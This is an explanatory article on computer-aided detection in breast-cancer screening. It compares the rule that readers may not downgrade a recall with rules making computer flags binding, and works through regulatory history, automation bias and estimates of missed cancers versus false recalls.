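# When mammogram readers may not change "recall" to "no recall": computer-aided detection rules, missed cancers and false alarms

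## How mammograms are read with computer help, and the errors that can follow

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, for a human reader to examine. The reader, usually a radiologist, then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Sometimes a reader decides on recall before seeing the computer's marks, then finds that the software has not marked the area that worried her. Under the usual protocol for older CAD, she may not change her decision to "no recall". This no-downgrade rule is easy to confuse with a binding-flag rule, under which the reader may not dismiss a case the computer has flagged, or may not do so alone. The value of either rule depends on how often readers and computers miss cancers and how often they raise false alarms.

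### Screening and recall

Screening programmes X-ray women without symptoms to find cancers early. In England, the National Health Service (NHS) invites women from age 50 up to 71 every three years. It screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). That is 9 cancers for every 1,000 women screened.

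Recall, which means calling a woman back because her mammogram looks suspicious, is much more common than cancer. NHS England (2025) reported that English services referred 68,664 women for further checks in 2023/24 and found cancer in 16,677 of them, so about three in four recalls were false alarms. The proportion was slightly higher in north-east Scotland, where de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, counted 3,642 recalls and 712 cancers among 83,265 examinations, or about four false alarms for each cancer.

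Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader recalls, and specificity is the share of normal cases that she does not recall. Because cancer is rare among screened women, one percentage point of specificity covers many more women than one point of sensitivity. If 100 of 10,000 women have cancer (a little above the English detection rate, since screening misses some cancers), one point of sensitivity is one cancer and one point of specificity is 99 healthy women.

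A reader can also trade missed cancers for false alarms, or the reverse, without getting better at her job. Her decision threshold is how suspicious a finding must look before she recalls a woman. If she lowers it, she will catch more cancers but also recall more healthy women. American radiologists recall more than 10% of women on average, while most European programmes recall fewer than 5%. Under the NHS guidance for readers, *Breast screening*, services with high recall rates should have more of their recalls reviewed. The guidance also warns that services recalling fewer than 2% of women are more likely to have low cancer detection rates.

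Some cancers are missed whatever the threshold for recall. A cancer found after a negative screen and before the next one is due is called an interval cancer. Not all interval cancers are reading mistakes, because some tumours were invisible or absent at the time of the mammogram. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, a study of double reading, cites a figure of 20–25% for those that reviewers can see on the earlier images when they know that a cancer followed. These are the cancers that a computer's mark might have helped readers catch.

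### One reader or two

In the United States, one reader normally decides alone, often with CAD. Most European programmes use double reading, in which two people examine every mammogram, and the NHS requires it. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* also favour double reading. The Commission's evidence summary gives it a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 96%, compared with 75% and 95% for single reading. At those rates, double reading would find eight more cancers among the 10,000 women above and recall about 100 fewer healthy women, though the uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

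When two readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration by a third reader or by a small panel that tries to reach consensus. Some NHS services also send cases to arbitration when both readers want a recall, to lower a high recall rate. The guidance in *Breast screening* states that an arbitrator can increase specificity but not sensitivity. This is because a cancer that both readers passed as normal does not usually reach the arbitrator.

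In double reading, someone else's judgement routinely overrides a reader's suspicion. The no-downgrade rule applies only when a reader would withdraw her own suspicion after seeing what the computer marked.

A second human opinion is also not always independent of the first. The second readers in the Scottish data began without knowing the first reader's verdict but could choose to look at it. De Vries and colleagues found that second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than themselves. The study found no harm to the service's results, but it did not include interval cancers, where harm from too much agreement would probably show.

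### What the software marks

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, approved its first CAD system for mammograms, the R2 ImageChecker M1000, on 26 June 1998. According to the approval order in the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database, the system draws the radiologist's attention to regions of interest after the initial reading is complete, to reduce "observational oversights". It is meant to help readers find cancers they would have recognised had they looked at the right spot.

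A mark of this kind, also called a prompt, does not give a diagnosis. The reader alone decides whether the marked area is a tumour, a harmless calcification or nothing much. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, describe the usual procedure with film mammograms. The reader first interprets the images as she always would, then activates the tool and looks at a digitised copy with the prompts on it. She checks whether she has overlooked anything and revises her assessment if she sees reason to. The current US regulation, reproduced in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, likewise allows such a device to direct a clinician's attention to parts of an image, but not to replace the radiologist's review or recommend a diagnosis.

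Alberdi and colleagues cite a reported sensitivity of up to 90% for the ImageChecker, meaning that it marked as many as nine cancers in ten. It also produced many false prompts, and one study counted an average of 2.06 prompts per case. At that rate, 1,000 screening examinations would produce about 2,000 prompts, but only nine or ten of the women would have cancer. Even if the system marked every one of those cancers on both standard views of the breast, about 99 prompts in 100 would be false. Readers therefore spent most of their time with the system correctly dismissing its prompts.

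Current AI systems usually give a score for how suspicious the whole examination looks, which older systems did not show. This matters for regulation because the FDA separates detection software, which only directs attention, from diagnostic software, which also gives an assessment such as the probability that a lesion is malignant. A reader can treat an ordinary prompt as a reason to look again, whereas a high score is already a judgement that the examination looks suspicious. A programme can also use scores to select a small group of examinations for special handling, which it could not do with prompts because the average mammogram had two of them.

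In its guidelines as of July 2026, the European Commission suggested adding AI support to double reading but advised against replacing two readers with one reader using AI. It rated the certainty of the evidence for both recommendations as very low.

### When the reader sees the marks

The same software can enter the reading at different moments, and the order matters for everything that follows.

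- **Prompts after a first look.** The reader examines the mammogram unaided and reaches a provisional decision, and only then do the prompts appear. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) calls this sequential or "second reader" use, a name that has nothing to do with the second person in double reading.
- **Prompts from the start.** The reader can see the computer's output at any time while she interprets the images. The FDA's term is concurrent reading.
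- **Prompts on request.** The software keeps its findings hidden until the reader asks for them, for instance because she wants to check one particular spot.

Real products do not always fit neatly into these categories. According to the device summary reproduced by Innolitics, the AI system MammoScreen is for use during the reading itself, but the reader turns on its marks with a control in the interface.

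The no-downgrade rule depends on a recorded decision made before the reader sees the computer's prompts, and only a first look without prompts guarantees one. If prompts are on the screen from the start, even the reader doesn't know what she would have decided without them. If prompts appear on request, she may well have decided before asking, but the rule can't be enforced unless she has to record that decision. A binding-flag rule doesn't require an earlier decision, so it can apply whenever the flags appear.

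### Misses and false alarms

A screening error is either a false negative (a missed cancer) or a false positive (a false alarm). The computer, the reader and the two combined can each make both kinds of error.

| | False negative | False positive |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | No prompt on the cancer | A prompt on a normal case |
| Reader, unaided | No recall for a woman with cancer | Recall of a healthy woman |
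| Reader and computer as a pair | No recall for a woman with cancer, after the reader has seen the computer's output | Recall of a healthy woman, after the reader has seen the computer's output |

Only the errors in the last row, those made by the reader and computer as a pair, affect the woman. She is not harmed if the reader finds a cancer the computer missed or dismisses a false prompt. Alberdi and colleagues regard the pair's false negative as the worse failure in breast screening, but add that unnecessary recalls and biopsies can do serious psychological and physical damage to healthy women and cost health services a lot of money.

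Researchers count the computer's errors and the reader's errors differently. Alberdi and colleagues count a cancer as missed by the computer if no prompt lands on it, even when there are prompts elsewhere on the mammogram. They count a reader as correct for recalling a woman with cancer, whichever feature led to the recall. When the same team examined 5,839 written reports by 50 readers on 59 cancer cases, they found that about 13.5% of the recalls were based on features that were not cancerous, so the women came back for tests even though the reader had not identified the tumour. The figure was much the same with and without CAD.

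How many cancers a reader and the software miss together depends on which cancers each one misses, as well as how many. Suppose that a reader working alone misses 25 cancers in 100 and the software misses 10. If she acts on every correct prompt and otherwise reads as she would alone, the pair will miss only the cancers that both miss. That could be none, if she finds all ten of the software's missed cancers herself, or all ten, if she overlooks them too. Software that misses more cancers on average might therefore leave fewer missed by the pair, provided that it fails on different cases from the reader.

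This arithmetic is based on the assumption that readers examine mammograms as they would without the computer. People often work differently when they have an automated aid.

### Omission and commission, compliance and reliance

The term "automation bias" comes from a 1998 study of pilots in a simulated flight, in which Mosier and colleagues sorted the pilots' mistakes into two kinds. An omission error is failing to act on a problem because the automated aid did not point it out. A commission error is following the aid's advice when that advice is wrong. Skitka and colleagues then found both kinds among students doing similar monitoring tasks in a laboratory. Many students followed the aid when it conflicted with their other instruments, even though the experimenters had told them that the aid was fallible and the other instruments were completely reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review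 of AI in clinical reasoning, describes later research that measured the bias in mammogram reading.

In screening, readers make an omission error when they fail to recall a woman because the computer didn't prompt her cancer. They make a commission error when they recall a healthy woman because the computer wrongly prompted a harmless shadow. Alberdi and colleagues point out that mammogram readers are in a harder position than Skitka's students because they have no reliable instrument to fall back on, only the prompts and often ambiguous images.

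These definitions cover only errors that the computer's prompts, or their absence, caused, and a single case cannot show the cause. If a reader passes over a cancer that has no prompt on it, she may have made an omission error, or she may have missed a cancer that she would have missed anyway. Telling the two apart requires comparing readings with and without the computer, preferably of the same mammograms, so the experiments matter as much as the clinical records.

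A second pair of terms, compliance and reliance, describes behaviour without assuming that it is mistaken. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) had students classify visual signals in a simulated production task with the help of a warning indicator that was either on or off. The students partly adjusted to how trustworthy the indicator was, but they kept responding to worthless warnings until the end of the experiment. Meyer took the results as a sign that compliance and reliance might be two separate dimensions of trust in a warning system, and explained the distinction more fully in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

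Compliance is acting because there is an alarm. In a study of readers using CAD, one said of a doubtful case that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go" and then leaned towards recall. Reliance is doing nothing because there is no alarm, as when a reader sees an unclear density, notes that the computer has not marked it, and sends the woman back to routine screening. Either may be sensible, because compliance with a correct prompt finds a cancer and reliance on a correctly unmarked image spares a healthy woman a recall. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) write in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that undue compliance produces commission errors and undue reliance produces omission errors.

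A reader who drops her suspicion because the computer has marked nothing is relying on the computer, and if the tissue is malignant, she has made an omission error. The no-downgrade rule forbids this reliance, but only once she has decided on recall. A binding-flag rule governs compliance instead, by requiring her to recall a flagged woman, or at least pass the case to someone else, whether or not she believes the flag.

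## What the rules forbid, and the reasons given for them

### The older rule in its sources' words

The no-downgrade rule goes back at least to the ImageChecker's 1998 label. Alberdi and colleagues quote its warning that a user "should not be dissuaded from working up a finding" because the device did not mark it. Working up a finding means ordering further tests, which in screening means recalling the woman.

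iCAD's *SecondLook Digital for Agfa CR Labeling and User Manual* (2009), which the American manufacturer wrote for customers outside the United States, has stricter wording. Once a radiologist has decided to work up a case, "the CAD marks must not change the decision", though they may lead her to other places she missed. In their 2009 paper, Alberdi and colleagues state the no-downgrade rule plainly and class a breach as "explicit diagnostic misuse" of the tool. The misuse is explicit because someone, even if only the reader herself, could identify it.

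These rules differ in scope. The ImageChecker label concerns only areas that the computer left unmarked, while iCAD's sentence covers any influence the marks might have. Whether a reader has broken either rule depends on why she dropped the recall. The procedure that Alberdi and colleagues describe, taken literally, would stop her from dropping a recall for any reason, even if she had looked again and recognised an old scar. It is the crudest version but also the easiest to audit, because a log can record when a decision changed but not why.

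iCAD also asked for something broader. Its warnings state that neither the presence nor the absence of a mark should influence the reader's view of whether a finding is malignant, or what she does about it. On that principle, she should judge a marked area as if the prompt were not there. The manual is not consistent about this, because elsewhere it lists the CAD marks among the things on which work-up decisions rest. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) for Second Look, the film-based forerunner of iCAD's product, is firmer: work-up decisions must rest on the mammogram and the clinical information, not on the printout of marks.

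### Which decisions each rule leaves open

Under a strict binding-flag rule, the reader must recall every woman whose mammogram is flagged. Under a mild one, a reader who wants to dismiss a flag must pass the case to someone else, such as an arbitrator. The table shows which final decisions a reader may make in each of the four possible situations, where "either" means that the reader may choose whether to recall the woman.

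| First look | Computer | Free reading | No-downgrade rule | Binding-flag rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Prompt | Either | Recall | Recall, or another reader decides |
| Recall | No prompt | Either | Recall | Either |
| No recall | Prompt | Either | Either | Recall, or another reader decides |
| No recall | No prompt | Either | Either | Either |

The two rules matter most in the middle rows, where the reader and the computer disagree. The no-downgrade rule determines the outcome when only the reader is suspicious, and a binding-flag rule determines it when only the computer has raised a flag. A service that adopted both the no-downgrade rule and the strict binding-flag rule would have to recall a woman if either the reader was suspicious at first look or the computer raised a flag.

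In laboratory studies where people report "target" or "no target", both rules would forbid changing "target" to "no target". That description is ambiguous because it doesn't specify whose "target" can't be changed. The no-downgrade rule stops readers from reversing their own verdict from the first look, while a binding-flag rule stops them from overruling the computer's. The documented rule for older CAD applies to the reader's verdict.

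iCAD did, however, let radiologists dismiss the computer's marks. It told them to use their own skills to decide whether a marked area needed work-up, and warned that 99.6% of all marks would fall on normal tissue or benign findings. The FDA took the same view of MammoReader, a rival system that it approved in January 2002. According to the summary reproduced in Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK* (the name under which the product now appears), the system helps with an overlooked cancer only if the radiologist agrees that the marked region is suspicious.

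These labels and summaries all left readers free to dismiss any mark, though an individual clinic may have had a stricter rule. Requiring recall for every mark would hardly have been workable, because with about two marks on the average examination, it would probably have meant recalling most of the women screened. By contrast, Alberdi and colleagues note that pilots must treat every message from TCAS, a system that warns of collisions between aircraft, as a genuine alert that demands an immediate response.

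The case for binding flags is that a correct prompt achieves nothing if the reader dismisses it. The FDA allowed for this when it estimated the benefit of Second Look. The manufacturer ran the software on mammograms containing 177 cancers that radiologists had originally missed, and it marked 111 of them. The FDA credited the software with only about 80, because a radiologist might look at a correct mark and still not act on it. This deduction was deliberately pessimistic and was based on how many members of a three-person panel had recommended work-up for each cancer without knowing the outcome. A binding-flag rule is meant to catch cancers of this kind, but it also means acting on false flags.

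### Why the reader's suspicion should stand

The main reason for the no-downgrade rule is that the FDA approved CAD systems to catch oversights, and a reader who is already worried about an area has not overlooked it.

A mark can also be missing for reasons unrelated to the tissue. iCAD did not design SecondLook to mark changes since the previous mammogram, asymmetry between the breasts, skin thickening or nipple retraction, all of which a reader may find suspicious. The software also limits the number of marks per examination, so it might leave an area unmarked only because other areas ranked higher.

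Another argument is that CAD used in this way cannot cause a missed cancer. Suppose that the reader obeys the rule and that her first look is as careful as it would be without a computer. Any cancer she finds at the first look still leads to a recall, whatever the computer marks. If she misses one, a prompt may still draw her attention to it, and without a prompt she misses it just as she would have without CAD. A reader using CAD can therefore catch more cancers than she would alone, but not fewer. Alberdi and colleagues summarise this reasoning as "could do no harm". The FDA accepted a version of it for Second Look in 2002, stating that the potential for missed lesions was no higher than in unaided reading as long as radiologists used the system as labelled.

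"No harm" here refers only to missed cancers. If the computer can add recalls but never remove them, the number of recalls can only stay the same or rise. The FDA drew this conclusion about MammoReader, whose readers recalled 15.1% of cases without the system and 18.1% with it. According to the summary in Innolitics, the callback rate is "necessarily increased" because the system is intended not to change a decision to work up a lesion. The increase was smaller in the trial of Second Look, where ten radiologists recommended work-up in 657 of 3,946 cases before they saw the computer's marks and in 677 afterwards.

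One reasonable objection is that the rule makes readers throw away information. If software marks most cancers, an unmarked area is less likely to be a cancer than a marked one, and an ideal decision-maker would take that into account. Alberdi and colleagues therefore warn that telling readers to ignore a missing prompt may be "normatively incorrect", meaning that it doesn't prescribe the best possible decision. They suggest that training could instead teach readers to give a missing prompt roughly the right weight. They consider ignoring it altogether a simple but suboptimal rule of thumb, and they doubt that readers can follow even this rule.

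How much information the rule discards depends on the cancer. The ImageChecker's reported sensitivity of up to 90% is an overall figure, but Diagnostic Imaging's *Ignoring breast CAD findings need not breach standard of care* describes a study by Brenner and colleagues in which CAD marked only 42% of 172 subtle cancers. If CAD leaves more than half of such cancers unmarked, a missing mark is a poor reason to drop a suspicion. The rule is crude, but it seems to discard the least information about subtle areas, where readers are most likely to look for reassurance and be tempted to break it.

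### Ignored prompts and the law

Brenner's team was interested in the opposite situation, in which the software marks an area, the radiologist dismisses the mark, and the area later proves malignant. Radiologists in the United States feared that the stored mark would count against them in a negligence claim.

The researchers collected 493 pairs of mammograms, each consisting of a negative screen and a later one that showed cancer. In 169 pairs, the early signs were so subtle that at most two of five radiologists recommended recall when they read the images without knowing the outcome. These pairs contained the 172 subtle cancers, and the radiologists judged 80% of the areas to look benign or normal. CAD marked 29% of the cancers that none of the five would have recalled, 49% of those that one would have recalled, and 59% of those that two would have.

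Brenner, a lawyer and clinical professor of radiology, concluded that a mark should not change the standard of care. A radiologist who dismisses a mark on a normal-looking area has done what most of her experienced colleagues would do. "The legal test for the law of negligence is not accuracy, but reasonableness," he told Diagnostic Imaging. If the lesion looked suspicious, she would have to explain why she had not recalled the woman, whether or not the software had marked it.

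This is an expert's opinion supported by a reading study, not a court ruling. Some of Brenner's co-authors came from R2 Technology, which made the ImageChecker and had an interest in reassuring its customers. The results could also help a claimant, because the software marked cancers more often when more of the radiologists were suspicious, so its marks were not random. In the radiologist's defence, marks shown in court are nearly always on tumours, whereas by iCAD's figure only about one in 250 of the marks a radiologist has to judge is on a cancer.

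A radiologist who withdrew a recall because the computer had marked nothing would presumably be in a weaker position, since she would have dropped her suspicion for a reason that the manufacturer's instructions rule out.

### American rules since 2017

For many years, every detection system for mammograms on the American market was meant for use after the radiologist had first looked at the images without prompts. The 2012 and 2013 approval summaries in Innolitics' *M-VU ALGORITHM ENGINE* and Innolitics' *PARASCRIPT ACCUDETECT 6.1.0* still describe software for use after the radiologist's initial read.

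On 24 March 2017, the FDA approved iCAD's PowerLook Tomo Detection for use while the radiologist reads the images, rather than only after a first reading without the software. It works on tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a stack of images through the breast. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2017), no other detection software for concurrent reading then existed for either ordinary mammograms or tomosynthesis. Accounts that say American radiologists must always view the images without the software first are therefore out of date. The requirement depends on the product, and radiologists using the older systems are still supposed to follow it.

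The software's main aim had also shifted away from catching oversights. To win approval, iCAD had to show that radiologists read faster with PowerLook and that their accuracy did not fall by more than a set margin. Radiologists could still dismiss the areas the software highlighted, and they had to, because it highlighted up to five in each set of images and produced false findings in every normal case.

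The FDA also listed among the risks a possible increase in false negatives, including cancers that radiologists would otherwise have found. iCAD's 2009 manual for its older product listed only a possible increase in false positives. One would expect this difference from the no-harm argument, which depends on a first look that the computer cannot influence.

The FDA then relaxed its rules for detection software in general. Since 1998 it had treated these systems as class III devices, the category with the strictest requirements, and had approved 11 of them for mammograms and other images. In the Federal Register (2018) it proposed moving them to class II, where a manufacturer can show that a new product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The change took effect on 21 February 2020.

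The Federal Register's final order, *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), requires a label to describe the intended reading protocol in detail but does not prescribe one. In response to a comment, the FDA said that software showing marks during the normal reading would probably fall within the new category. It rejected a proposal to retrain clinicians periodically in the correct protocol. It considered the labelling requirements sufficient protection against misuse, and noted that it had received no reports of problems with these devices in the previous ten years. The lack of reports is weak evidence about this kind of misuse, because a cancer that a radiologist passes over for lack of a mark looks like an ordinary reading error, and nobody has an obvious reason to report it as a fault in the device.

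Current FDA guidance adds little for mammography. *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) recommends that manufacturers explain when in the workflow a clinician should use the software. The guidance applies to products for colon scans, lung scans and chest X-rays, and is not legally binding.

Newer AI systems that also score suspicion fall under a separate regulation for combined detection and diagnosis. One of them, MammoScreen, gives a score from one to ten for each finding, each breast and the whole mammogram. The FDA cleared its fourth version in July 2025 for use during the reading. In the summary reproduced by Innolitics, however, the professional reading the mammogram is "the sole decision-maker" in every case.

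### When there is no first look

When the software's marks are on the screen from the start, the no-downgrade rule has no earlier decision to protect. A reader may notice a faint density, see that the software has not marked it, and move on within a few seconds. The rule was meant to prevent this, but it leaves no withdrawn recall for anyone to find.

The 1998 warning still makes sense in these conditions because it does not mention a first look. A clinic can tell its readers not to dismiss a suspicion just because the software did not mark it, but it cannot check whether they comply. Bringing back a recorded first look would make that check possible, but would take up some or all of the time that concurrent reading is supposed to save.

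A binding-flag rule still works here, and a service can limit it to the examinations with the highest scores. The strict version is hard to reconcile with MammoScreen's labelling, under which decisions about a patient should not rest solely on the software's analysis. The mild version is more compatible with the labelling, because a high score obliges the reader to get another opinion but a person still decides whether to recall the woman. Some recent AI trials have used similar arrangements.

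## What each rule does to missed cancers and false alarms, in numbers

Under a strict binding-flag rule, a woman is recalled if either the reader decides to recall her or the computer flags her mammogram. The pair therefore misses a cancer only when both miss it, but every false flag becomes a false recall, in addition to the reader's own false recalls.

*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, a study of Danish screening, gives realistic values for a modern AI system. The first reader recalled 63.5% of the women with cancer and 2.3% of the healthy women. At one of its two settings, the AI alone flagged 63.6% and 2.5%. If their errors are independent, both miss 13% of the cancers (0.365 × 0.364), so a binding rule, which recalls every woman flagged by either, would raise sensitivity to 87%. Neither would flag 95.3% of the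 healthy women (0.977 × 0.975), so the rule would falsely recall the other 4.7%.

Among 10,000 women of whom 80 have cancer, the reader alone would find 51 cancers and recall 228 healthy women. With binding flags, the reader and the AI together would find 69 cancers and recall about 470 healthy women. That is about 13 extra false recalls for each extra cancer found, which many services might accept. But if the reader and the AI miss the same cancers, the flags would help find almost no extra cancers, and false recalls would probably still rise.

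The milder rule, which sends flagged cases to arbitration, misses some of the extra cancers but avoids some of the false recalls. The Danish arbitrators recalled 91% of the women with cancer and 47.5% of the healthy women whose cases they reviewed. If they did equally well on the AI's extra flags, they would catch about 17 of the 18 or 19 extra cancers and cut the extra false recalls from about 240 to 115. This is only a rough guide, because they were settling other kinds of cases.

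### What the no-downgrade rule guarantees

Let s₁ be the reader's sensitivity at the first look, and u the share of her first-look misses that she recalls after seeing the prompts. If she never withdraws a recall, her final sensitivity is

s₁ + (1 − s₁)u

Since u cannot be negative, the result is at least s₁. Under this rule, therefore, the prompts cannot make her miss a cancer that she had already decided to recall.

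The rule against changing "recall" to "no recall" does not guarantee that a reader will find as many cancers with computer-aided detection (CAD) as she would without it. Suppose her unaided sensitivity, s₀, is 0.75. With CAD, her sensitivity before she sees the prompts, s₁, might be slightly lower, say 0.70, perhaps because she knows that prompts will follow. If the prompts then lead her to recall a tenth of the cancers she missed, her final sensitivity is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.73. Out of 100 cancers, she finds 73 with CAD, compared with 75 without it, even though she always obeys the rule.

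She finds more cancers with the prompts than she otherwise would only if u is greater than (s₀ − s₁)/(1 − s₁), which here is 0.05/0.30, or 0.167. The prompts must help her find more than five of the 30 cancers she missed at the first look, because she would otherwise have found five of them.

The same arithmetic applies to healthy women. Let f₁ be the share the reader recalls at the first look and v the share of the rest she recalls because of the prompts. Her final false-recall rate is f₁ + (1 − f₁)v. If she would have recalled 5% unaided, but recalls 4% at the first look and then 2% of the rest, her final rate is 5.9%. It would be lower than her unaided rate only if v were less than 0.01/0.96, or about 1%. That is possible. In the approval trial of Second Look, the radiologists had passed 3,289 cases before they saw the marks and added a net 20 recalls afterwards, which is 0.6% of cases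 of all kinds.

A lower s₁ can be the right choice. *Implications of unchanged detection criteria with CAD as second reader of mammograms* (Bornefalk, 2006) used decision theory to find the best thresholds for a radiologist who reads each mammogram first without the computer's marks and then with them. Under very general conditions, she should be stricter about recalling women at the first look than she would be without CAD, because the marks give her another chance to catch cancers she passes over. Bornefalk fitted the model to a study of 12,860 women and estimated that a stricter first look could have cut recalls for masses by 15%, with a relative loss in sensitivity of about 1.5%. For microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium), the figures were 7% and 0.2%. Bornefalk advised taking the direction of the result more seriously than its size.

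The rescue rate u is the share of first-look misses that the computer prompts correctly, multiplied by the share of those prompts on which the reader acts. If the computer prompts 40% of her misses and she acts on a quarter of these prompts, u is 0.10, as in the example. A strict binding-flag rule makes her act on all of them, so u becomes 0.40 and her final sensitivity 0.82. The no-downgrade rule does not change u and only stops her from withdrawing recalls. If she would otherwise have withdrawn 2% of her correct recalls, the rule prevents 1.4 missed cancers in every 100 cancers.

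### The price of binding prompts

A binding-flag rule also forces the reader to act on every false prompt. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) gives the counts needed to estimate the effect of this for older CAD. Eight experienced readers at two British screening centres re-read mammograms from 1996 with the ImageChecker. Each reader noted any abnormalities unaided, then looked at the prompts and decided whether to recall the woman. Nobody acted on these decisions, because the women's outcomes were already known.

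The software prompted 555 of 861 randomly chosen normal cases, or 64%. The readers recalled 45 of the 861, 40 with a prompt and five without. If every prompt had required a recall, they would have recalled all 555 prompted women plus the five without prompts, and the false-recall rate would have risen from 5% to 65%.

Readers missed 186 of the 312 cancer cases with complete data. A binding rule would also have recalled 86 of these women, because their mammograms had a prompt somewhere, but only 22 had a prompt on the cancer itself. The other 64 would have been recalled because of a prompt in the wrong place.

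Gilbert and colleagues used an unusual sample, which included many cancers that doctors diagnosed only years later. The original 1996 screen had found 85 of the 315 cancers, and 181 were found at the next screen in 1999 or afterwards. Some of those 181 were probably invisible in 1996, so the readers were not necessarily wrong not to recall them.

In a group of 10,000 women with 80 cancers, the rule would add about 5,900 false recalls and catch six more correctly prompted cancers, or roughly 1,000 false recalls per extra cancer. If every woman with cancer who had a prompt anywhere is counted, the rule would catch 22 more cancers instead of six, with about 270 false recalls for each. These estimates assume that the healthy women resemble the 861 normal cases, that the cancers resemble the 312 cancer cases, and that readers would behave the same way if prompts were binding.

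The assumption about cancers is unfavourable to the software because so many of those in the sample were found late. Under a more favourable assumption, the reader misses 20 of the 80 cancers and binding prompts recover all 20, but there would still be about 300 false recalls for each cancer recovered. English screening currently has about three false alarms for every cancer it finds.

A binding rule causes so many false alarms because the software prompted normal cases almost as often as cancer cases. It put at least one prompt on 65% of the cancer cases and 64% of the normal ones, so recalling every woman with a prompt would have worked about as well as recalling 64% of women at random. The prompts were useful because they marked particular places for a reader to judge, and a binding rule removes that judgement. Readers recalled 82% of the cancer cases with a prompt on the tumour and 7%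 of the prompted normal cases, though they would have spotted many of the tumours without a prompt.

The same data give a rough estimate of how many false recalls the no-downgrade rule leaves in place for each cancer it stops readers from missing. Among women whose mammograms had no prompts, the readers recalled eight with cancer and five who were healthy. Scaled to 10,000 women in the same way, that is about two cancers and 58 false recalls. If the readers had dropped all these recalls for lack of a prompt, they would have spared about 28 healthy women a recall for each cancer they missed. The counts are so small that the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, but it is still far below 1,000.

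A binding rule adds far fewer false recalls for each extra cancer it catches when the system flags fewer examinations. A system that flags only the 1% of examinations with the highest scores flags 100 women in 10,000, so a binding rule can add at most 100 recalls. If the rule catches one cancer that the reader would have missed, it adds at most 99 false recalls. If it catches four, it adds at most 96, or 24 per cancer. The rule cannot help when a cancer's score falls outside the top 1%.

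At a less selective setting, computer-aided detection can still add only a moderate number of false recalls for each extra cancer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI system with first readers on 115,973 women from five screening services. The AI flagged 6.5% of the women and detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000, while first readers recalled 5.5% and detected 7.54. Among 10,000 women, the AI must therefore have flagged at least 18 cancers that the first reader missed. Since it flagged only about 650 women, making its flags binding on a single reader would add at most 35 false recalls per extra cancer. This limit holds however much the AI's flags overlap with the reader's recalls, but it counts any flag on a woman with cancer as a detection, whether or not further tests would have found the tumour.

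*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a more general result for pairs whose final decision always follows the human and the computer when they agree. Such a pair is more accurate than either alone only if, when they disagree, the decisions that side with the human are right more often than wrong, and so are the decisions that side with the computer. Binding prompts from older CAD would fail this test, because on the scaled figures the software would be right for fewer than one in 200 of the women whom it prompted and the reader passed.

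Accuracy in this sense treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, which no screening programme does. With 80 cancers in 10,000 women, a service that never recalled anyone would be 99.2% accurate. Campagner and colleagues also point out that when a disease is rare, requiring the human and the computer to agree may be more accurate than following the human alone, because it reduces false alarms. For screening, the number of false recalls per extra cancer found is a better guide, because a service can decide how many it would accept.

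### Diversity: which cancers the computer finds

The Danish example assumed that the reader and the AI make independent errors. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, explained why this is unlikely and why it matters. They treated the reader and the software as engineers treat two redundant safety devices, where a second device is useful only if it works when the other fails. Some cancers are harder to see than others, and a cancer that is hard for the reader may also be hard for the software. The probability that both fail to detect one is

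(computer's miss rate × reader's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the reader and the software tend to miss the same cancers and negative if they tend to miss different ones. In the earlier example, where the reader misses 25 cancers in 100 and the software misses 10, independent errors would leave 2.5 that both miss.

This formula covers only whether the reader notices the tumour. She must then judge it correctly, and a prompt does not help if she has already seen the area and thinks it harmless. Strigini and colleagues doubted that anyone could separate noticing from judging in practice, or that prompts leave a reader's judgement unchanged. They therefore built a second model that needs only the reader's overall miss rate when the computer succeeds and when it fails. They illustrated it with invented but realistic figures for two classes of cancer.

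| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cancers | 90% | 10% |
| Computer misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses when the computer succeeds | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses when the computer fails | 18% | 90% |

With these figures, the pair misses 189 cancers in 1,000. Suppose that engineers can cut the software's misses to a tenth, but only for one class of cancer. The pair would then miss 187 if the engineers chose the easy cancers and 171 if they chose the difficult ones.

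Improving the software on difficult cancers helps readers more than improving it on easy ones, but it lowers the average miss rate of the software tested alone by less, from 10.4% to 6.7% rather than to 4.7%. A buyer who compared the two versions by average sensitivity would therefore pick the one that helps readers less. Easy cancers are common, but the reader's miss rate for them hardly depends on the prompt, so most of the improvement on them does not help the reader.

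Even with perfect software, the pair would miss 166 cancers in 1,000, because readers sometimes fail to recall a cancer that the computer has marked. Under a strict binding-flag rule, if readers otherwise behaved as before, the pair would miss a cancer only when both the reader and the software missed it. With the original software, that would happen for 48 cancers in 1,000, 37 of them difficult ones. This is the strongest numerical argument for binding flags, but it doesn't account for false recalls.

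Real readers and computers seem to miss many of the same cancers. Alberdi and colleagues analysed the decisions of 50 readers and found a strong correlation between human and computer errors. CAD tended to prompt the cancers that readers would have recalled anyway and to miss the ones they would have missed. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a similar finding that lesions difficult for radiologists are also difficult for newer AI.

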